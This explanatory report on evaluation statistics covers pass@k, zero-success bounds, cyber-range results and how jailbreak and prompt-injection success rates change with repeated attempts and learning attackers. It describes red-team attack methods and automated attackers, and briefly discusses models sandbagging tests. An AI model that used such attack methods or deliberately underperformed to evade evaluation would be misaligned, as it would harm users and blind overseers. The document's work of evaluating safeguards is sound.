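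The strongest recent evidence of a reliable dangerous capability comes from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs show, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 78%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

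### Matching attempts to the threat

The number of attempts an attacker can make depends first on what each one costs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the model's quickest run at about $50. At that price, $5,000 buys 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

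That figure assumes nobody stops the attacker after a failure. On a live network, a failed attempt can set off an alarm. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and an 8% chance of detection, the attacker's chance of succeeding before detection is at most 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, however many attempts the budget allows. This is the formula for success before damage, with detection in place of damage. An attacker working offline on a private copy of the software doesn't face this limit. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching, so the results don't show how often the models would have succeeded before defenders reacted.

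Extra attempts also help only if the attacker can recognize a success. An attacker can run a software exploit and see within seconds whether it works. A biological protocol can look convincing on paper but fail in the laboratory, and finding out takes materials, skill and time. A group might get 100 protocols from a model but be able to test only three. If each protocol has a 5% chance of working, the group has a 14% chance of success, although pass@100 is over 99%. For threats like this, k should be the number of answers the attacker can test, which may be far smaller than the number the model can write.

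The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on the attacker's skill. People who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. An expert can therefore select among several answers, but a novice gets something closer to the average one. The testers also reported that the model converged on the same design however they prompted it. When answers are this similar, a hundred of them may contain only a few different ideas, and formulas that assume independent attempts overstate the benefit of asking again.

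| Threat | Cost of a failed attempt | Can the attacker recognize success? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing an exploit on a private copy of the software | Computing time | Yes, by running it | pass@k with a large k |
| Breaking into a monitored network | Computing time and possible detection | Usually | Success before detection |
| Biological work by a skilled group | Laboratory time and materials | By experiment | pass@k, where k is the number of experiments |
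| Biological advice to a novice | Wasted effort | Rarely | Average success rate |
| Attacking many similar targets | Computing time per target | Usually | Average success rate |

### What zero successes prove

A claim that a model can't do something usually rests on a series of failures. After n failures in a row, the highest per-attempt success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that gives such a series a 5% chance:

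(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten failures, this gives a limit of 26%. A model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts more than 95% of the time. For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

Putting this limit into the pass@k formula gives the highest plausible chance that an attacker succeeds within m attempts, 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

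| Failures observed, with no successes | Attacker makes 1 attempt | Attacker makes 10 | Attacker makes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | up to 95% | up to almost 100% |
| 100 | up to 3% | up to 26% | up to 95% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% | up to 3% | up to 26% |
| 10,000 | up to 0.03% | up to 0.3% | up to 3% |

If the evaluator makes only as many attempts as the attacker will, a complete lack of success is almost no reassurance, because the attacker's chance could still be 95%. To bring it down to 5%, the evaluator needs 0.05^(m/n) = 0.95. Solving for n gives

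n = m × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58m

If an attacker has ten attempts, the evaluator therefore needs about 584 failures. At $50 per run, the attacker would spend $500 and the evaluator $29,200. If the attacker has 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would need about 58,400 failures, which would cost $2.9 million.

Combining failures from different tasks requires fewer attempts per task but proves less about each one. Ten failures on each of 20 tasks make 200 failures, which give an upper bound of 1.5% on the *average* success rate. The rate could still be 26% on one task and zero on the other 19, for an average of 1.3%. An attacker who can choose among the tasks will look for the one with the highest success rate.

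Like the earlier formulas, these limits assume resampling, so an attacker who learns from failures or writes better prompts may exceed them.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of runs by testing the stages of an attack separately. If an attack has two stages and the model gets through each 5% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 0.25% of runs. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 1,200 runs without a success, whereas a few dozen attempts at each stage would probably produce some successes. The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, can be measured this way because it has 32 steps. But multiplying the rates works only if success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, and if the evaluator knows the route. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no intentionally planted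 route, so its designers could not have listed every stage in advance.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

An upper limit shows which success rates remain plausible, but not how much a series of failed attempts should change our beliefs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for *red-team* evaluations, in which testers act as attackers. It compares a dangerous model, which produces harmful output at rate p per trial, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate, r × p. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, because safety reports often include claims that a risk has been halved.

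A *clean result* is one with no harmful output in n trials. To update the odds that the model is dangerous, the evaluator multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a clean result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from an acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and tests it with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. If a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 7%. If the rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01%, it falls only to 49%. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, because even a dangerous model would probably have passed.

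Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. The table shows how many trials a clean result needs to reach each of three strengths of evidence.

| Effect on the odds of danger | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
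| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is dangerous and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one, the last row applies. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

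These numbers depend on the assumption that an acceptable model still does harm half as often as a dangerous one. That assumption suits a comparison between two versions of a chatbot better than a test of whether a model can design an attack, because an acceptable model may be unable to design one at all. If the acceptable model never does harm (r = 0), the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)ⁿ and the required number of trials falls by about half. For rare harms, that reduces the number from 920,000 to 460,000, which is still unrealistic.

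Under the same assumption, a single harmful output oddly counts as evidence that the model is acceptable. A dangerous model, with a harm rate of 1%, should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, while an acceptable one should produce between two and three. Kaur's calculation is correct, but it applies only when some harm is acceptable. A single reproduced success disproves the claim that a model can't do something at all, unless the checker made a mistake.

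Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. When an expert tries 100 prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial and warns that counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Similar prompts cause a milder version of this problem. For example, if a benchmark has 520 prompts in groups of 25 related ones, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the benchmark provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

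### Tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones

A failure is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have succeeded. Let q₁ be the probability that a dangerous model succeeds under a given test procedure, and q₀ the probability that an acceptable model does. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In an example by Kaur, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If a benchmark gets harmful output from a dangerous model once in 1,000 prompts, and from an acceptable model half as often, it takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide the same evidence.

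If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. If it succeeds against 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable models, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of a test's quality, because the attack may work equally well on acceptable models.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem, since even a dangerous model may fail them. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant that the network was impossible to break into. The Astra models' successes ruled that out. These models now serve as what Kaur calls a *positive control*, a reference model that has the capability and shows how often the test detects it. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78%, so it would fail at most 22% of runs. If less capable models always fail,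 one failure by a new model reduces the odds that it is as capable as Astra by a factor of at least 4.5. This applies only if the setup is the same, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave Astra a head start.

A positive control may also mislead if the new model *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. The reference model's success rate would then overstate the test's ability to detect danger in the new model. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is some reassurance, but the company also considers the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert tasks undetected.

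### How developers combine attempts

Anthropic's biological tests mostly use averages, and its cyber tests use several rules. The table lists them alongside Zero Energy. Firefox 147 tests whether a model can turn web browser crashes into working exploits, and *ExploitBench* measures how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws.

| Test | Attempts | How the attempts are combined | Threshold or comparison |
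|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequence design | 8 per model | Mean | 75th percentile and best of the human participants |
| Viral shell (capsid) prediction | 8 per model and condition | Mean | A specialized protein model |
| Virology questions with images | Several | Mean | Average score of experts |
| DNA screening evasion | Several | One full success counts for each pathogen | All 10 pathogens |
| Firefox 147 | 250 per model | Share of successful trials | Other Claude models |
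| *ExploitBench* | 3 in each of 41 environments | Highest level reached, and mean | Other models |
| Zero Energy | 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of successful runs | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |

A model can cross a threshold on its best attempt but not on its mean score. In the RNA test, models analyze laboratory measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. Anthropic compares each model's mean with the results of 57 people from the field. Mythos 5.1's mean passed the lower benchmark, which is the participants' 75th percentile. One of its eight prediction attempts also beat the best human participant, so under a best-of-eight rule the model would have met the higher benchmark on that measure.

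Whether the evaluation should have reported the best of eight predictions as well as the mean depends on the threat model. An attacker doesn't have the test's answers and would need laboratory experiments to find out which prediction was best. For a group that can't do such experiments, the mean is appropriate. A well-equipped group could test several designs and keep the best one, so an evaluator concerned about such a group should also report the best of eight.

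The DNA screening test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA. A pathogen counts if the model meets all five criteria for it even once, but reaching the threshold requires success on all ten pathogens, whereas an attacker may need only one. Mythos 5.1 met the criteria for one pathogen, and only once. However, Anthropic doubts that a passing design would necessarily work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

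Anthropic also tested whether models learn from earlier attempts at the RNA task. It gave them eight reports by an older model, along with the reports' scores, and asked them to improve on the methods. This setup is closer to how a persistent attacker would work than eight separate attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without the reports. But the models also had 24 hours instead of two, and twice as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports.

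OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for High and Critical capabilities, which are OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also includes exploratory tests for which counting successes would make little sense. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Averaging several estimates is reasonable here, but taking the best one would reward a model for giving contradictory answers.

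Even tests with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and Anthropic's card both list a test called AAV capsid packaging prediction. Anthropic runs it in five versions, which give the model different tools and training data. Comparing the companies' results would require the same version as well as the same attempt rule.

A test needs a clear threshold as well as a clear rule about attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from other high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

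In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's November system card for the successor to Mythos 5.1. Teams used the model on difficult biological problems for up to 16 hours, and no team's report to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This is better evidence of a missing capability than a low average would be, because even the best report scored low. But Mowshowitz points out that it is unclear what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how many attempts the test needed.

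### Time limits and budgets

A test can also miss a capability because each attempt ends too soon. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes. With a five-hour limit, all 12 runs would have ended in failure. The zero-success calculation would then have put the success rate at no more than 22%, when with enough time it was at least 78%. (The model might have worked faster if it had known about the limit, as agents in the *SEAR* study did.)

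The upper limit on the success rate after a series of failures is therefore valid only for the same budget per attempt. More short runs would have lowered it, from 22% with 12 runs to 3% with 100, and made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Before concluding that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator should give at least some runs much more time and check whether the runs had stopped making progress before their budget ran out.

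The institute's two ranges also show how quickly the useful measure can change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The blog post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber and a later version of Mythos Preview solved it "on their best attempts", which is evidence that they could do it at least once. By December, the two Astra models were solving a harder range in every completed run. An evaluator who had waited for consistent success on The Last Ones before reporting a risk would have lost much of the warning time.

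### Do many attempts exaggerate the danger?

A critic could object that a score over 100 attempts makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Most users get an ordinary answer, and the best of 100 may be useless to someone who can't identify it. If a developer responds to such a score with stricter safeguards, they also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic says that its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, the general release of the same model, will continue to block some harmless requests as a precaution.

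This objection is strong for biological advice to novices, who can't test or judge many answers. It is much weaker for software exploits, because an attacker can often tell whether an exploit works by running it. In both cases, evaluators can address the objection by scoring the model at the number of attempts assumed in the threat model. If an attacker can make 100 attempts unnoticed and recognize a success, pass@100 is the attacker's chance of succeeding, and a score for a single attempt would understate the danger.

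Scores over many attempts can also give early warning of what later models will do routinely. The blog post *It was in the system card* gives Anthropic's results for 250 trials of Firefox 147:

| Model | Working exploits | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% | up to 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | up to almost 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | up to almost 100% |

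The last column assumes that every crash is equally easy to exploit, which gives the highest possible figure for ten attempts. Opus 4.8 usually failed on a single attempt, so a reader might have dismissed the risk. Its direct successor, Opus 5, succeeded on more than half of its single attempts, close to the highest rate Opus 4.8 could have reached with ten. One pair of models doesn't establish a general pattern, but a capability that takes ten attempts today may take only one after the next release.

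A test can overstate danger for reasons unrelated to the number of attempts. In the Zero Energy runs, there were no defenders or cyber safeguards, and the model had a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so it would score 100% on pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 alike. To find out how much the test overstates the danger to a real company, the institute would have to add defenders and correct the setup error.

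## Testing resistance to jailbreaks when a refused request can be repeated

Jailbreak tests measure how often a model's safeguards fail, whereas dangerous-capability tests often remove the safeguards to find out what the model can do. In the simplest jailbreak test, testers send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses, but a single refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse if asked again.

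If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful response, one attempt will almost always end in a refusal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the chance of at least one harmful response in 90 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. One refusal is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, by the same zero-success calculation that applies to dangerous capabilities.

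### What an attack success rate estimates

Researchers use attack success rates to compare models, defenses and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that each rate estimates an underlying probability, and that three choices determine which one: the threat model, the judge and the aggregation rule. The threat model defines what counts as harmful, which requests the attacker wants answered, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. The judge applies the definition of harm to each response. The aggregation rule, which is part of the attempt rule, combines the verdicts on all responses to a request into one result.

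Two rates can be compared only if these choices match or the differences don't affect the conclusion. Otherwise the rates measure different things, and larger samples would make each rate more precise without making them comparable.

| Choice | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Requests | One test asks for weapons advice, the other for tips on dating apps |
| Attacker's access | One attacker practices on the target model, the other on a different model |
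| Aggregation | One test counts any success in 392 responses, the other scores a single response |
| Judge | One judge looks for refusal phrases, the other rates how useful the response is |

In most jailbreak studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of *requests* that the attacker gets answered, however many attempts that takes. The name can be confusing because it sounds like the share of attempts that succeed.

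### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear mismatch in a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method, GCG. Huang and colleagues concluded that the new method was more effective.

For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a similar model judged it. For GCG, they judged one response per request. An attack that worked on only 0.1% of attempts at every request would score 32% with 392 responses per request, slightly more than GCG scored with one. An attack that worked on 1% of attempts would score 98%.

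GCG produces 500 successive versions of its prompt, so a fairer test could have tried 392 of them and counted the attack as successful if any worked. The published figures are not enough to work out the result of that test, so it remains unclear which method was better.

The same study also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

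Both results are possible because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests succeed 80% of the time and the 80 hard ones 5% of the time. The average success rate is 20% at both temperatures, but ASR@49 rises from 20% to 94%.

Repeated attempts also change what counts as a good attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one response that their judge counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The two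 studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, but there is little reason to call a method sophisticated if it can't clearly beat simple repetition.

The 83% is weak evidence of how often the model gives dangerous help, though. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and Llama 2 had already answered 31% of them on the first attempt in the original study. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. The result is still strong evidence that the comparison needed a baseline with 50 attempts.

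### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. Three automated judges scored the responses. The first counts a response as harmful if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier that estimates how risky a response is. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which uses the criteria of an existing test called StrongREJECT to rate how specific and convincing a response is.

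The table gives average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for all eight.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first under two judges and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The first judge counted these responses as successes because they contained no refusal, but they were useless to an attacker.

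The judges can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict, because their order depends on the attack. The classifier counts far more translation attempts as successes than Qwen3-30B does, but it finds no successes for DeepInception, where Qwen3-30B finds 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues did not have independent human labels for the responses, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

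Even a single judge can be unfair if it makes different errors on different models. Let α be the true success rate for one response, t the share of harmful responses that the judge recognizes, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, it labels 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones as harmful, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. For model B, it labels 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones as harmful, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks much less safe, although the two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

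This has happened in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare for other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. If t and f are known, solving the equation for α corrects the measured rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

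This gives 50% for both models in the example. The correction works only for single responses, because a judge's false alarms accumulate over many attempts.

### How a new attempt rule reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the attempt rules for two attacks on Vicuna. Originally, DeepInception got one response per request, while the other attack, which rewrites the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The percentages in the table are based on Qwen3-30B's judgments.

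| Attack | Original rule | Success rate | New rule | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original rules but trailed by 50 points under the new ones. With 50 requests, the difference between two rates has a standard error of 9 or 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

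The cause is less certain because the new rule gave rewriting both fewer responses and fewer starting points, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Even with equal numbers of responses, the effort differs, because rewriting makes extra calls to the model to revise the request and check for refusals. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge for this purpose. Qwen3-30B also helped generate prompts or guide the search in two of the eight attacks, so its judgments may favor those attacks.

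DeepInception also improves less than the basic formula predicts. If every request had a 32% success rate per attempt, five attempts would succeed at least once on 85% of requests, compared with the observed 66%. The gap is another sign that some requests are harder than others.

### One hundred repeats of the same request

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times with identical wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

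| Judge | Requests answered with one attempt | Requests answered within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with criteria | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt per request, all three judges rated the model perfectly safe. With 100 attempts, it failed on either half or all of the requests, depending on the judge. An informal reading of the responses put the failure rate at about 42%, close to the 50% from the judge Qwen3-30B. Both figures are imprecise because the reader used personal judgment instead of fixed criteria and the paper doesn't fully specify how it selected responses.

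A low success rate per attempt would explain the perfect score for single attempts. If every request had a 0.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, half of them would succeed within 100 attempts, but one pass through all 50 requests would have a 71% chance of producing no successes. A test of this size therefore can't distinguish a model that never answers from one that answers half of the requests within 100 attempts.

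Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses less likely without making them impossible. They treat this as a hypothesis, since some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that a judge mistakenly accepted. Judging by the manual reading, such text explains only part of the increase. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the success rates of attacks on it are a poor guide to current models.

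This 50% isn't comparable with the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from a version of the same model, because the two experiments used different requests, judges, temperatures and numbers of attempts.

### Success per attempt and scenarios ever broken

Recent developer reports distinguish how often an attack works from whether it ever works. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both measures for Beam, a model that anyone can download. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection uses "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that succeeded and "break rate" for the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Jailbreak studies usually call this second measure the attack success rate, or ASR@k, with k up to 200 in this case.

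Few of Shade's attempts succeeded in any area. Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry, but most of those in the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations. Reflection explains that the share of successful attempts is low partly because Shade deliberately explores many dead ends. An attacker that wastes more attempts makes the model look safer on this measure, even if it breaks the same scenarios.

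Most of the published figures for several values of k concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, but the calculations are the same. The last column of the table below shows what the result would be if all scenarios were equally easy to break and all attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, a technology news site, and the rest from Anthropic's September system card. The Decoder does not specify the setup for the Opus 4.5 test, but all the others ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

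| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Reported ASR@k | If all scenarios were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |
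| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 200 | 67.5% | almost 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% | 45% |

The simple formula's estimate of the share of scenarios broken is close for 10 or 15 attempts but far too high for 100 or 200, because the scenarios differ in difficulty. The actual share is still many times higher than the success rate per attempt. For example, an attack on Opus 5 that succeeds in 3% of attempts eventually succeeds in 27 of 40 coding scenarios.

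A safeguard can also greatly reduce the success rate of single attempts while barely helping against an attacker who can make 200. In a harder version of the coding test, Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. For Claude Fable 5.1, the probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40.

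The drop in the table from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 4.8% for Opus 5 can't be read as an improvement in resistance, because the number of attempts and the attacks both differ. For its September card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark and left out models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

Some leaderboards use the same name for the per-attempt measure. In results from an earlier competition, Gray Swan gives a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest "ASR", 1.47%, because people broke it in 1,613 of 110,089 chats. Someone who reads 1.47% as the share of harmful goals an attacker could achieve would greatly underestimate the risk.

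A single success among a huge number of attempts can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in a later Gray Swan competition and broke every one. With an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, even a model that failed once in 7,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. It was therefore close to inevitable that every model would fail, so the result doesn't distinguish resistant models from vulnerable ones.

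In mid-2026, few developers published enough data for such calculations. A VentureBeat comparison of safety documents found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. Google and Meta did not report results for repeated attempts.

### Counting only attacks that always work

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measures how reliable an attack is by counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". This resembles pass^k, whereas ASR@k resembles pass@k.

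One study tested four attacks on five models with two judges. When it required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The study concluded that the usual single verdict exaggerates how well attacks work.

The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same verdict every time, the success rates did not fall. Testing an attack's reliability requires ten new responses, because ten verdicts on the same response only test whether the judge is consistent.

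Requiring all ten verdicts to agree that a response is harmful is also a poor way to correct for a judge's randomness, because it rejects real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Taking the majority verdict would be much more accurate in this case. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes less compute and removes most of the randomness, but the judge can still repeat the same wrong verdict.

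The paper's other experiment does use new responses. While searching for jailbreaks, the researchers accepted a prompt only after it had worked up to ten times in a row, each time with a new response. Prompts that had worked ten times scored 12 to 30 points higher on the later ten-verdict test than those that had worked once. A search that stops at the first success often picks a prompt that was merely lucky, just as the best of ten runs is usually a lucky run. (The precision of all these results is unclear, since the paper mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.)

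The all-attempts measure reflects an attack's reliability, which matters to someone who wants to reuse one prompt many times. But it would be dangerous as a safety score because it falls as the evaluator makes more attempts. A developer could make any imperfect attack look harmless by requiring enough successes in a row.

### Attackers who learn

The formulas for ASR@k no longer apply when the attacker learns from refusals. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%.

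The table of prompt-injection results can't show whether attackers learned, because learning raises ASR@k relative to the simple formula while differences between scenarios lower it, and the two effects can offset each other. An evaluator can test for learning by making a fixed number of attempts at every request, continuing even after a success. If later attempts succeed more often than earlier ones across the whole set, the attempts are not independent. Stopping at the first success would bias this test, because only the harder requests would get later attempts.

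Repetition can raise the success of different attacks at different rates even when attempts are independent, as it did for letter scrambling and ADV-LLM. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that adding an adversarial prompt changed how success grew with the number of samples, from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth.

Learning before the test can matter more than the number of attempts during it. Gray Swan trained one version of Shade on Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts per scenario, with no probes in place:

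| Model | Successful attempts, first attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose more than thirtyfold, even though the model, the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. The ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also reversed. Anthropic traces much of Fable 5.1's result to a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in both tests was due to that older model. The Fable 5.1 figures are therefore a poor measure of the new model alone, though they fairly measure the product.

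Tests with a fixed set of attacks can miss this kind of attacker. In one test, Reflection planted the same message in 949 episodes and redirected Beam in 3.1% of them. After Reflection added a short instruction to ignore such messages, the rate fell to 0.3%. Reflection stresses that this test measures resistance to one fixed attack. Shade, which could search for better attacks, succeeded in most of its prompt-injection scenarios. The setups differed in other ways too, but the low rates in the first test clearly did not predict the results of the second.

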